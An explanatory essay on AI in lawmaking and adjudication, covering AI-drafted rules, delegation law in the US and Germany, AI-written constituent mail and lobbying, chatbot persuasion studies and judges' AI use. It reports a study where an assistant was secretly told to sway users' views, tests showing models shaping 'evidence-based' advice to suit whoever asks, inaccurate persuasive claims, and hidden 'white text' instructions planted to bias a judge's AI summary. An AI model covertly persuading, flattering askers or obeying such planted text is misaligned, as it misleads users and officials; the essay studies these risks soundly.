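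In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that would be legally binding. Mike Horton, a former acting head of AI at the department, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write its rules. Better models may well supply the missing text, but they will not replace staff who would notice such an omission. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

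By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished, according to a staff member. A department employee said the presenter seemed to want staff to "proofread this machine product". By August the department was also using AI agents to sort public comments and detect whether they were favourable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg report. Neither use is delegation, because an official must still issue the final rule. But together they could leave that official reading an AI's draft alongside an AI's summary of the objections to it.

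Plans of this kind have tended to run late. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, and said this would save "93% of Man Hours". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the expected wave of regulatory actions had not appeared. Two administration technology officials also doubted the Transportation Department's claim to lead the government in AI rule-writing, which one of them called "very much a marketing thing".

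Virginia has used AI to review existing rules. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 51, which set up a pilot in which an AI tool scans the state's regulations and guidance documents. The tool flags provisions that contradict a statute or duplicate one another and suggests simpler wording. An executive order cannot override the state's law on administrative procedure, so an agency that accepts a suggestion must still amend the regulation through the usual process. Youngkin left office in January 2026, and any later governor can end the pilot with a new order. Vulcan Technologies, the startup that supplied the tool, disputes some press reporting about its clients, which is a reason to judge the programme by the order rather than by coverage of the company.

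### What American law allows

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not give it away. In practice, the Court lets Congress delegate a great deal. Since 1928 it has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the only year it struck down statutes for lacking one was 1935.

The Court has been more suspicious of private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) it rejected a statute that let a majority of coal producers and miners set labour terms for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve or change them. A private body may therefore help make a rule if a government agency keeps control.

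The most recent test came in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contribution rate each quarter, using projections from a private non-profit company. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found enough guidance in the statute, which limits the commission to raising what is "sufficient" for the programmes. She also found that the company only advises while the commission decides. Yet under FCC regulations, the company's projections and the resulting rate count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

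This gives default approval some legal support. An agency could plausibly let an AI system calculate a quarterly rate by a method the agency had set, and let the figure take effect unless someone objected. The decision would support an agency much less if the AI chose the policy, because the FCC's regulations forbid the company to make policy or interpret unclear provisions. A court would also have to decide what sort of body an AI system is. If the agency runs the model and controls changes to it, the output looks like the agency's own work, but if a vendor can retrain the model without the agency's permission, the vendor starts to resemble the coal producers of 1936.

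Self-updating standards are harder to defend. When a federal agency incorporates an outside publication into a regulation, federal rules limit it to a particular edition, so later revisions don't become law automatically. A Pennsylvania statute without such a limit told doctors to rate injured workers' disabilities by "the most recent" edition of an American Medical Association guide, and the ratings could limit a worker's benefits. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck down this requirement because the legislature had let a private association change the law whenever it revised its guide. The legislature responded by naming one edition. An AI standard that changed every month would face the same objection, with far more editions, though courts in other states may be more lenient.

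Federal courts would almost certainly strike down a law that gave an AI system the power to make rules. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that only properly appointed "Officers of the United States" may exercise powers such as rule-making. Congress could not override that holding by statute, so the change would require a constitutional amendment or a decision by the Court to overrule it.

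AI proposals raise no such constitutional difficulty, but an agency must still show reasoned decision-making under the Administrative Procedure Act. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. A rule can still survive review, because a court reviews the agency's stated reasons, and an official can adopt a reason that an AI suggested after checking that it is sound.

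It would be harder to prove that the official never checked the draft. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that courts should not normally examine how an official reached a decision. A company challenging a regulation could point to a bad argument or an unanswered comment in the record, but it would struggle to get a court to consider how long the official spent on the draft. The law therefore restricts openly giving authority to AI more effectively than it prevents officials from signing off on AI drafts as a formality.

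### Germany's stricter rule

German law requires the legislature to decide more itself than American law does, where a statute can leave major choices to an agency if it offers some guiding principle. Article 80 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows a statute to authorise the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to issue regulations, but the statute itself must fix the content, purpose and scope of that authority. The Federal Constitutional Court has added that parliament must settle essential matters itself, especially those that affect basic rights.

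A German minister could use AI to draft a regulation, provided parliament had already made the essential decisions. Letting the draft take effect unless the minister objects within 14 days looks legally doubtful, because Article 82 of the Basic Law requires the authority that issues a regulation to certify it, and silence would hardly count as certification. Parliament could not authorise an AI system to issue regulations itself, because AI is not on Article 80's list of those who may be given that power.

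The Constitutional Court might accept self-updating standards. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, it upheld a statute requiring plants to take the precautions necessary under the current "state of science and technology". The court accepted that a standard that changes as knowledge advances can protect people better than a fixed one. But parliament had decided to allow nuclear power, and officials and judges still had to work out what the standard required. The ruling might therefore support letting an AI system update a technical threshold, but it offers little support for letting one decide which risks the public must accept.

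Germany's Basic Law also bars any amendment that affects certain principles, including that all state authority comes from the people. This ban would probably cover an amendment giving an AI general power to make law. The US Constitution has no similar provision to stop such an amendment.

### The case for delegating, and the trouble with accountability

Slow rule-making causes real problems. Al Hammadi told an audience in Dubai that commercial self-driving vehicles were already operating while the Emirati government was still preparing the Cabinet decision to regulate them. The number of regulations has also grown, and the General Secretariat says overlaps and redundancy make them very hard to monitor. No official can keep a whole country's law in mind, but an AI system that can compare every provision with every other might find contradictions that have troubled people for years.

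The argument is most convincing for the kind of review Virginia does, because people can check the results. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should not use AI where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can verify that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but verifying that it is consistent with all of them is much harder. By the same reasoning, a lawyer can check each conflict that a tool flags. Nobody can easily confirm that the tool found every conflict, but a missed one leaves the law no worse than before. The agency can treat every finding as a proposal, so this kind of review doesn't require delegation.

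The argument from speed depends much more on giving up control. Ascher wants agencies to use only as much AI output as humans can review. Suppose Gemini drafts a rule in 20 minutes and a lawyer needs two weeks to check it. Each lawyer can finish about two rules a month, however fast the software becomes. The department can go faster by hiring more lawyers, finding more reliable ways to check drafts, or checking less. Default approval and self-updating standards make it easy to check less, because a rule takes effect whether or not anyone has looked at it.

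Supporters can answer that officials have always relied on fallible subordinates. Ascher accepts this and says that the risks of AI exist to some degree in every hierarchical workplace. An agency might reasonably let a well-tested system update a technical figure without checking every calculation, much as it now trusts its statisticians.

People want more than accuracy from whoever makes the rules. Even a perfect forecast of river pollution does not settle how much income farmers should lose for cleaner water. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, and a legislative committee can summon a minister to explain the choice. If an AI system's rule took effect because the minister did not object within 14 days, the committee can still blame the minister but may learn little about why the rule exists. The law professor Bridget Dooling, whom Ascher quotes, warns that "if you skip the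 writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". Officials who rely on AI for long enough may also lose the skill to do the work themselves, even if repealing the delegation would be legally simple.

Frequent changes also make it harder for the public to take part. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer in Dubai, said in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* that clients can expect faster regulatory shifts and closer, real-time oversight. The Emirati white paper ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", although officials advertise the 70%. A large company may be able to buy software that tracks every change, but a farmer who plans a season around one fertiliser limit cannot easily adapt to a new one each month, and would have little chance to object before the limit changed again.

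## AI systems that lobby and advise lawmakers

People who want to change a law but don't hold office must persuade officeholders or the voters who elect them. AI systems can write to legislators in the name of constituents, do much of a professional lobbyist's work, answer lawmakers' questions, and try to persuade voters. All four can shift influence over legislation, but none gives an AI system formal authority.

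| Activity | Who appears to speak | Whose aims it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from constituents | A voter | The voter's, if the voter agreed to the message, and otherwise those of whoever ran the campaign |
| Professional lobbying | A lobbyist or company | The paying client's |
| Advice that a lawmaker asks for | A neutral assistant | The lawmaker's, unless the developer or the training data has slanted the answers |
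| Persuasion of voters | A campaign, or a chatbot that people use for other things | Those of whoever instructs the chatbot |

### Letters in a constituent's name

Legislators have long read their mail as a sign of what voters care about, partly because writing a letter takes effort. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who both teach government at Cornell University, tested whether a language model could write letters that pass for mail from voters. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters taking a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health care and education. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, wrote new letters using these as examples. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, or between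 four and five each.

*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by humans and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The gap was statistically significant but small, and it varied by issue. Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's letters did slightly better on education, though this could be chance, and worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but by only about four percentage points.

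A reply suggests that the office took the writer for a real constituent, but the experiment did not measure whether the letters changed any votes. Some offices also caught the fakes. One letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, and legislators from small districts told the researchers that they could spot a false name at a glance. A current model would rarely make the Rebecca Johnson mistake, and a campaign could give it a voter list and local news to supply the district details that the 2020 letters lacked. However, staff now have much more reason to suspect a machine than they did in 2020.

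Before language models, people could detect fake mail by its repeated text. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, one campaign sent more than eight million and a college student sent seven million. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. A language model can word every message differently at almost no cost.

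A case in Southern California shows what this can look like in practice. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air that more than 17 million people breathe, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology republished, found that they came from CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the firm, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

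When the district's staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written and knew nothing about it. In February 2026 it was still unclear who had paid for the campaign and how many people's names it had used without consent (CleanTechnica, *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate*, 2026). State lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate the following month. One of them, Senator Ben Allen, said public comments must "reflect the views of real people" (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

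Planning Magazine reported that the emails swayed the board. They may have, since the result would have reversed if two members had switched their votes, but nobody has shown that any member voted because of the emails. The three denials prove that some messages were unauthorised, but not how many. Consent matters more here than authorship. A resident who clicks a button to have software write an objection to the rule has still objected to it, much like someone who signs a form letter.

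### Small amendments and the automated lobbyist

Lobbyists often do their most valuable work by getting a few words into a long bill. The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" to describe small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways that few readers would notice. McKay studied 564 amendments that the Senate Finance Committee considered for the Affordable Care Act in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some amendments included lobbyists' comments directly in their text, and these were more likely to pass when the group had given money to particular senators on the committee.

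*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a March 2023 essay by Sanders and Schneier on Schneier on Security, describes a three-part system that could find such amendments. A language model trained on past bills and amendments would generate huge numbers of small changes and estimate whether a human reader would notice what each one does. An economic model would then calculate which changes would earn the client the most. A third model, of the relationships among legislators, donors and interest groups, would work out how to get the best ones passed, for instance by estimating whether a contribution of a given size would flip a vote.

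The essay's example of human lobbying is a 2013 Massachusetts bill that limited the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it, and they aimed to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. A person had to think of that strategy, and a firm can afford only so many people to do such work. Software could look for similar openings in every bill before every state legislature.

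Sanders and Schneier called the full system theoretical, and no publicly known amendment has come from one. The hardest part in 2023 was turning legal text into figures that an economic model could use. That looks much easier now that AI agents can often finish a day's skilled work. Outside advocacy groups are already asking chatbots for bill text, according to Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026). However, drafting a bill is far easier than finding six words in someone else's bill that are worth $50 million to a client.

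At about the same time, John Nay of Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics tested a simpler part of the job. In *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, he gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title, subjects and summary of a bill in Congress, and a company's description of its business from its annual filing. The model had to decide whether the bill might affect the company, explain why and state its confidence. If it judged the bill relevant, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

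In a test by John Nay, GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 pairs. Always answering "no" would have scored 70.9%, or about 20 fewer correct answers. The previous version of the model scored 52.2%. Nay considered the improvement between versions the important result, which is reasonable because lobbying firms would be using later models.

The sample letter, written for the drug company Alkermes, is about a bill that would make the government negotiate the prices Medicare pays for medicines. It warmly supports the bill, including the negotiations, and only then asks for extra incentives for drug companies to take part. That position may have gone against the company's interests. The model could write like a lobbyist before it could reliably identify what the client wanted, so human review at that stage protected the company as much as the public.

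Nay's larger worry is that if software writes more of the arguments that reach Congress, the debate could drift towards policies that neither citizens nor the lobbyists' clients would have chosen. This could happen even without a hostile AI, and it would also weaken the case for law-following AI.

AI companies' own political spending is a separate matter because people choose the positions and approve the payments, and the ordinary rules on lobbying and campaign money apply. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the argument over AI regulation. This spending may well shape AI law more than any chatbot has, but it works the same way as political spending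 by other industries.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

Lawmakers answer to voters, so a campaign that changes voters' minds can also change what lawmakers are willing to support. In the largest test of chatbots as persuaders, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

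A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

A model's persuasiveness depended mostly on how much information it gave. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

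When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to make it more persuasive, because telling one model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims without a significant gain in persuasion. A more likely explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

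Hause Lin and colleagues published a second study in Nature on the same day. Two months before the 2024 election, they paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The shifts were about 10 points among opposition voters in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shifts also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters probably had much firmer views of Trump than of psychedelics.

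Participants in the Nature experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and they talked to it because they were taking part in a study. Outside a study, few people argue with software about the minimum wage. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. They then secretly told it to argue against some voters' views on a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

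Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about it moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Measured as votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign shifted opinion by about one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The main obstacle was getting users to talk about the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had encountered any argument about basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still never encountered one.

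The result is good evidence against the fear that an AI company could quietly persuade its users to support a policy. A company that pushed harder would risk drawing wide attention, as xAI did in May 2025 when Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. A one-point effect could still decide a close election, but the experiment can't confirm that even this effect exists.

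Campaigns can use chatbots openly to persuade voters, and they have started to. Javaid (2026), in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, reported that bots trained to sound like a candidate were holding text conversations with American voters. Two survey experiments estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* Traditional methods still reached large numbers of people more effectively.

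Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour. So if a lawmaker receives thousands of signatures gathered this way, they are weaker evidence of how far opinion has moved than they seem.

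Chatbots sometimes steer voters without anyone intending it. In the last week of Japan's election campaign in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party invented voters should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to those with left-leaning views, according to Stanford FSI, an institute for international studies. The researchers attributed this to the information the models could find online. If real voters took that advice, the party would gain support that neither it nor the AI companies had arranged.

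### Whether lawmakers would be as easy to move

None of these experiments tested legislators, and there are good reasons to expect smaller effects on them. A legislator usually has a public record, a party and donors to consider, so changing position carries political risks that a survey participant does not face. Staff can check doubtful claims, and opposing lobbyists may argue the other side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation, but lobbyists also build relationships with legislators in person.

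Other differences suggest that lawmakers might be easier to sway. Legislators vote on hundreds of technical clauses about which they have no prior opinion, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income because weakly held views should be easier to shift. Lawmakers who consult a chatbot also bring up the subject themselves, which removes the obstacle that defeated the secret campaign. In another part of the study, which is a closer match, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant and gave some of them a version slanted in favour of social media. The slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the secret campaign on basic income, and most of the shift remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot might have an effect of roughly that size on a minister who asks it about a bill, though nobody has tested this.

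Some politicians already consult AI systems. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that it is hard to see how structuring a digital minister's thoughts falls outside his job. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that he tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found even its specific wording astonishing.

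AlgorithmWatch also tested models with requests like those an official might write, asking for an evidence-based view on whether to regulate AI strongly. The model answered, with medium confidence each time, that the evidence supported strong rules when the request came from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat who favoured regulation, and caution when it came from the office of Merz, a Christian Democrat worried about the burden on companies.

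In another test, the same argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a Swiss economic institute and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead rate the argument higher when it came from the foundation, since an argument that has convinced an opponent may be especially strong. The tests were small, and the answer did not flip every time.

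A model that agrees with whoever is asking hardens lawmakers' existing views rather than moving them towards anyone's goal. Two members of a committee can each arrive with an "evidence-based" briefing against the other's position. Evidence then has less influence, as does any adviser who would have told the minister something unwelcome. A model with a consistent slant would be more worrying because it would push every lawmaker who used it in the same direction.

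There is still little research on this use of AI. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the official explanatory statements for Romanian bills, but did not study politicians using the models. It warns that errors can compound when a legislator with little time relies on a model with limited knowledge of Romania. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026) offers guidelines for lawmakers and parties, but notes that its examples may not fit AI agents that act with less prompting.

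### What the law requires of AI lobbying

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Software is not an individual, so an AI system cannot be a lobbyist under the Act. This makes little difference when a registered firm uses AI, because the firm must still report its clients, its income and the issues it works on.

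Software could free a company from having to register under the Act if it replaces enough of the time an employee spends lobbying. Suppose a company's only lobbyist spends ten hours of a 40-hour week lobbying, or 25%. If an AI system takes over the research and drafting, and lobbying drops to six hours, or 15%, the employee no longer meets the Act's definition of a lobbyist. A company that employs no lobbyist need not register, even if it now contacts Congress twice as often. The Act also excludes campaigns that urge the public to write to Congress and comments that an agency has invited through a public notice, so it would cover very little of what CiviClick does.

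State rules on lobbying disclosure vary widely. When Sanders and Schneier surveyed them in 2023, nine states did not make lobbyists report their pay. North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, by which time the legislature had probably voted. An essay on Schneier on Security recommends that lobbyists publish what they asked for and why within days of a meeting. This would work equally well whether a person or an AI system had thought of the request.

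A ban on AI lobbying would raise First Amendment problems, because the amendment protects speech and the right to petition the government. An AI system has no recognised right to petition, but the people and companies who use it do. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on corporate spending in referendums, reasoning that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking. A lawyer could use the same reasoning to defend AI-written letters. A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend, since the Court held in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) that Congress may make paid lobbyists reveal who funds them. Requiring ordinary voters to label their letters as AI-written would be more doubtful, because the Court has protected anonymous pamphlets.

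The law gives some protection even to deception meant to influence lawmaking. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against truckers and made it look like the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court disapproved of the method but held that antitrust law did not forbid it.

Using a real person's name without consent is riskier, but not always clearly illegal. The federal law against false statements covers submissions to agencies, but it covers submissions to Congress only in administrative matters and official investigations. A forged comment to a federal regulator may therefore be a crime under that law, which probably doesn't cover a forged letter to a senator about a bill. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent, but only if the purpose is to harm, intimidate, threaten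 or defraud someone. Prosecutors in the air-quality case would have to argue that opposing a rule in a neighbour's name served one of those purposes.

Someone who invents a constituent is not impersonating a real person. California has a separate law against bots that hide that they are bots, but as enacted it covers only deception meant to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, which does not include a vote by an air-quality board.

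When the law does apply, the penalties are likely to fall on contractors rather than the companies that fund them. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake, and that the broadband industry had funded a campaign responsible for about 8.5 million of them. Contractors had promised to obtain real people's agreement but made much of it up. Several contractors paid penalties, but the broadband companies did not, because investigators found no evidence that they knew about the fabrication. A company that buys public support through two layers of consultants can therefore stay within the law even if the support turns out to be fake. AI makes such support cheaper to produce without changing the company's legal position.

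### Cheap advocacy and crowded inboxes

Cheaper lobbying could also help people who have never been able to afford it. A tenants' association with no staff could use software to read every housing bill, flag the relevant ones and draft testimony by the next morning. Nay thought that lower costs might help non-profits and individuals more than well-funded organisations. Sanders and Schneier raised the same possibility in Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying*, but doubted that it would happen. They expected AI to strengthen those who already had insiders with access to the legislature and donors with money, because lobbying still needs both.

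Their doubt is well founded for lobbying that depends on access, but less so when a group's main problem is learning of a bill in time. The tenants may never outspend a developers' association, but they have a better chance of defeating a clause that harms them if they learn about it before the vote.

Offices can also protect themselves by giving less weight to mass mail. They are free to do so because the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not oblige officials to listen to anyone in particular. Brookings suggests that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. Kreps is fairly relaxed about the adjustment and told Blackwood that moving from letters to email was arguably a bigger change than moving from email templates to GPT-3.

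Discounting email would hurt some constituents more than others, however. A company with a lobbyist can still reach a senator who has stopped trusting email, but a night-shift worker who lives four hours from the capital loses her only channel. Fake mail could therefore shift influence towards professional lobbyists even if it never fooled a legislator. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned experiment on a related danger, that people who know about AI-written mail may stop contacting their representatives.

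Checking a sample of the mail, as the air-quality district's staff did, would hurt honest writers much less than ignoring all of it, but the check has to happen before the vote. If one in ten of 20,000 messages were unauthorised and 50 randomly chosen senders answered a query, an average of about five would deny having written, and the chance that none would is about one in 200. People who never wrote may be less inclined to answer, and invented people cannot answer at all, so a low response rate would also be a reason for suspicion.

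## How much of a judge's work an AI may lawfully do

A judge has to rule on the cases that parties bring, whereas legislators can ignore the letters and briefings they receive. The rulings of higher courts also bind the judges below them. American law already lets clerks do much of the research and drafting for the decisions a judge signs.

A judge's work on a case has four steps: finding the relevant law, summarising the evidence and arguments, writing out the reasons, and deciding who wins. An AI system could attempt any of them. Court rules on AI use are mostly stricter for the later steps, where breaches are also harder to prove. For example, anyone with a legal database can discover that a cited case does not exist, but usually only the judge knows whether the AI made the decision.

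### What American judges report

The best figures on actual use come from a December 2025 survey of federal judges by researchers at Northwestern University. Of the 502 randomly chosen judges they asked, 112 answered. Among those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.

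Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 1.8% of the judges, or about two, used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and that the same share used it to "make decisions". The share who used AI to "inform decisions" was 4.5%, but that phrase could mean anything from reading an AI's summary to asking it who should win.

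The margin of error is about nine percentage points, which does not account for differences between the judges who answered and the 390 who did not. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and some may not have wanted to admit using it. We can be certain only that about 69 of the 502 judges, or 14%, had used AI. Only six appeals judges answered, although their rulings shape the law most. The survey left out the Supreme Court and the state courts, and its figures are now a year old.

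Several judges were unsure what AI their staff used. About 20% of the judges formally banned AI in their chambers, and 24% had no official policy. One judge described a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake.

### Research and summaries

No general rule of American law stops a judge from using software to find the law. Judges have searched electronic databases for decades, and they may look beyond the cases the parties cite. The rules on facts are stricter. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids judges from independently investigating the facts of a case. A judge could therefore ask a chatbot for cases on negligence, but could not ask it whether the junction where an accident happened is dangerous.

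In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named parties who were not in the case and quoted words the law does not contain. Lawyers in each case noticed the errors. When the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for an explanation, Wingate said a law clerk had used an AI tool. Neals blamed an intern and banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, as Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes.

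Lawyers found these errors because they had a reason to check the citations. They would have had much less evidence of a mistake if the AI had cited only real cases but missed the one that favoured their client. A party can still point the judge to that case, which is good protection when both sides have competent lawyers but does little to help a party without one.

Summaries can leave out evidence in the same way. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising text as a potentially useful task for AI, but says judges "must always read the underlying documents". The guidance also warns about "white text", which software can read but people cannot see. A party could use it to hide an instruction telling the judge's AI to describe that party's evidence as undisputed. The other side might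 find the instruction by examining the file, but could not find out whether the judge had read 2,000 pages of evidence or a two-page summary, because English judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

### Signing reasons that someone else wrote

Later courts follow a ruling's written reasons, so an AI that drafts them has more influence over the law than one that summarises a file. A draft has less influence if the judge has already decided. Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he knew well. He put its paragraph in a judgment because it matched what he was about to write.

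Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas wrote 130 pages of findings and legal conclusions in the traditional way and released them before having an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public documents in the case. He told Bloomberg Government that a checked AI draft could have given the parties an answer in two months instead of ten. The estimate comes from a single case, and Rodriguez already knew the evidence thoroughly when he read the AI's version. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for the initial drafts of some orders, which gives the AI more chance to shape her thinking.

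In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic boy's family did not have to pay fees for his treatment, and he quoted ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024 and found no breach of due process, because Padilla had reached his decision and the reasons for it before he consulted ChatGPT. The court held that AI may assist judges but not replace their reasoning, called on judges to disclose and verify what they use, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines. Asking whether the judge decided before consulting the AI is a sensible test, but the evidence will usually come from the judge.

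American courts have an older rule about text that a judge did not write. After a trial without a jury, a federal judge must state findings of fact, and some judges ask the winning side to draft them. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985), a woman said a city had refused to hire her as recreation director because of her sex. The trial judge announced that she had won, asked her for proposed findings and let the city respond. The judge's final version differed considerably from her draft, and the U.S. Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings represented the judge's own conclusions.

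The Court added, more broadly, that even when a judge adopts proposed findings word for word, "the findings are those of the court", and an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1996) later quoted this statement in a case where the judge had copied one side's draft, and observed that most courts disapprove of the practice. One reason, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Jones v. International Paper Company*, is that a judge who does not analyse the evidence personally is more likely to overlook something important.

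If a judge may sign findings written by a lawyer whose job is to win, it is hard to see why signing an AI's findings would be unlawful in itself. But in *Anderson*, the city saw the lawyer's draft and could challenge it before the judge signed it, whereas the parties will normally never see what an AI gave the judge.

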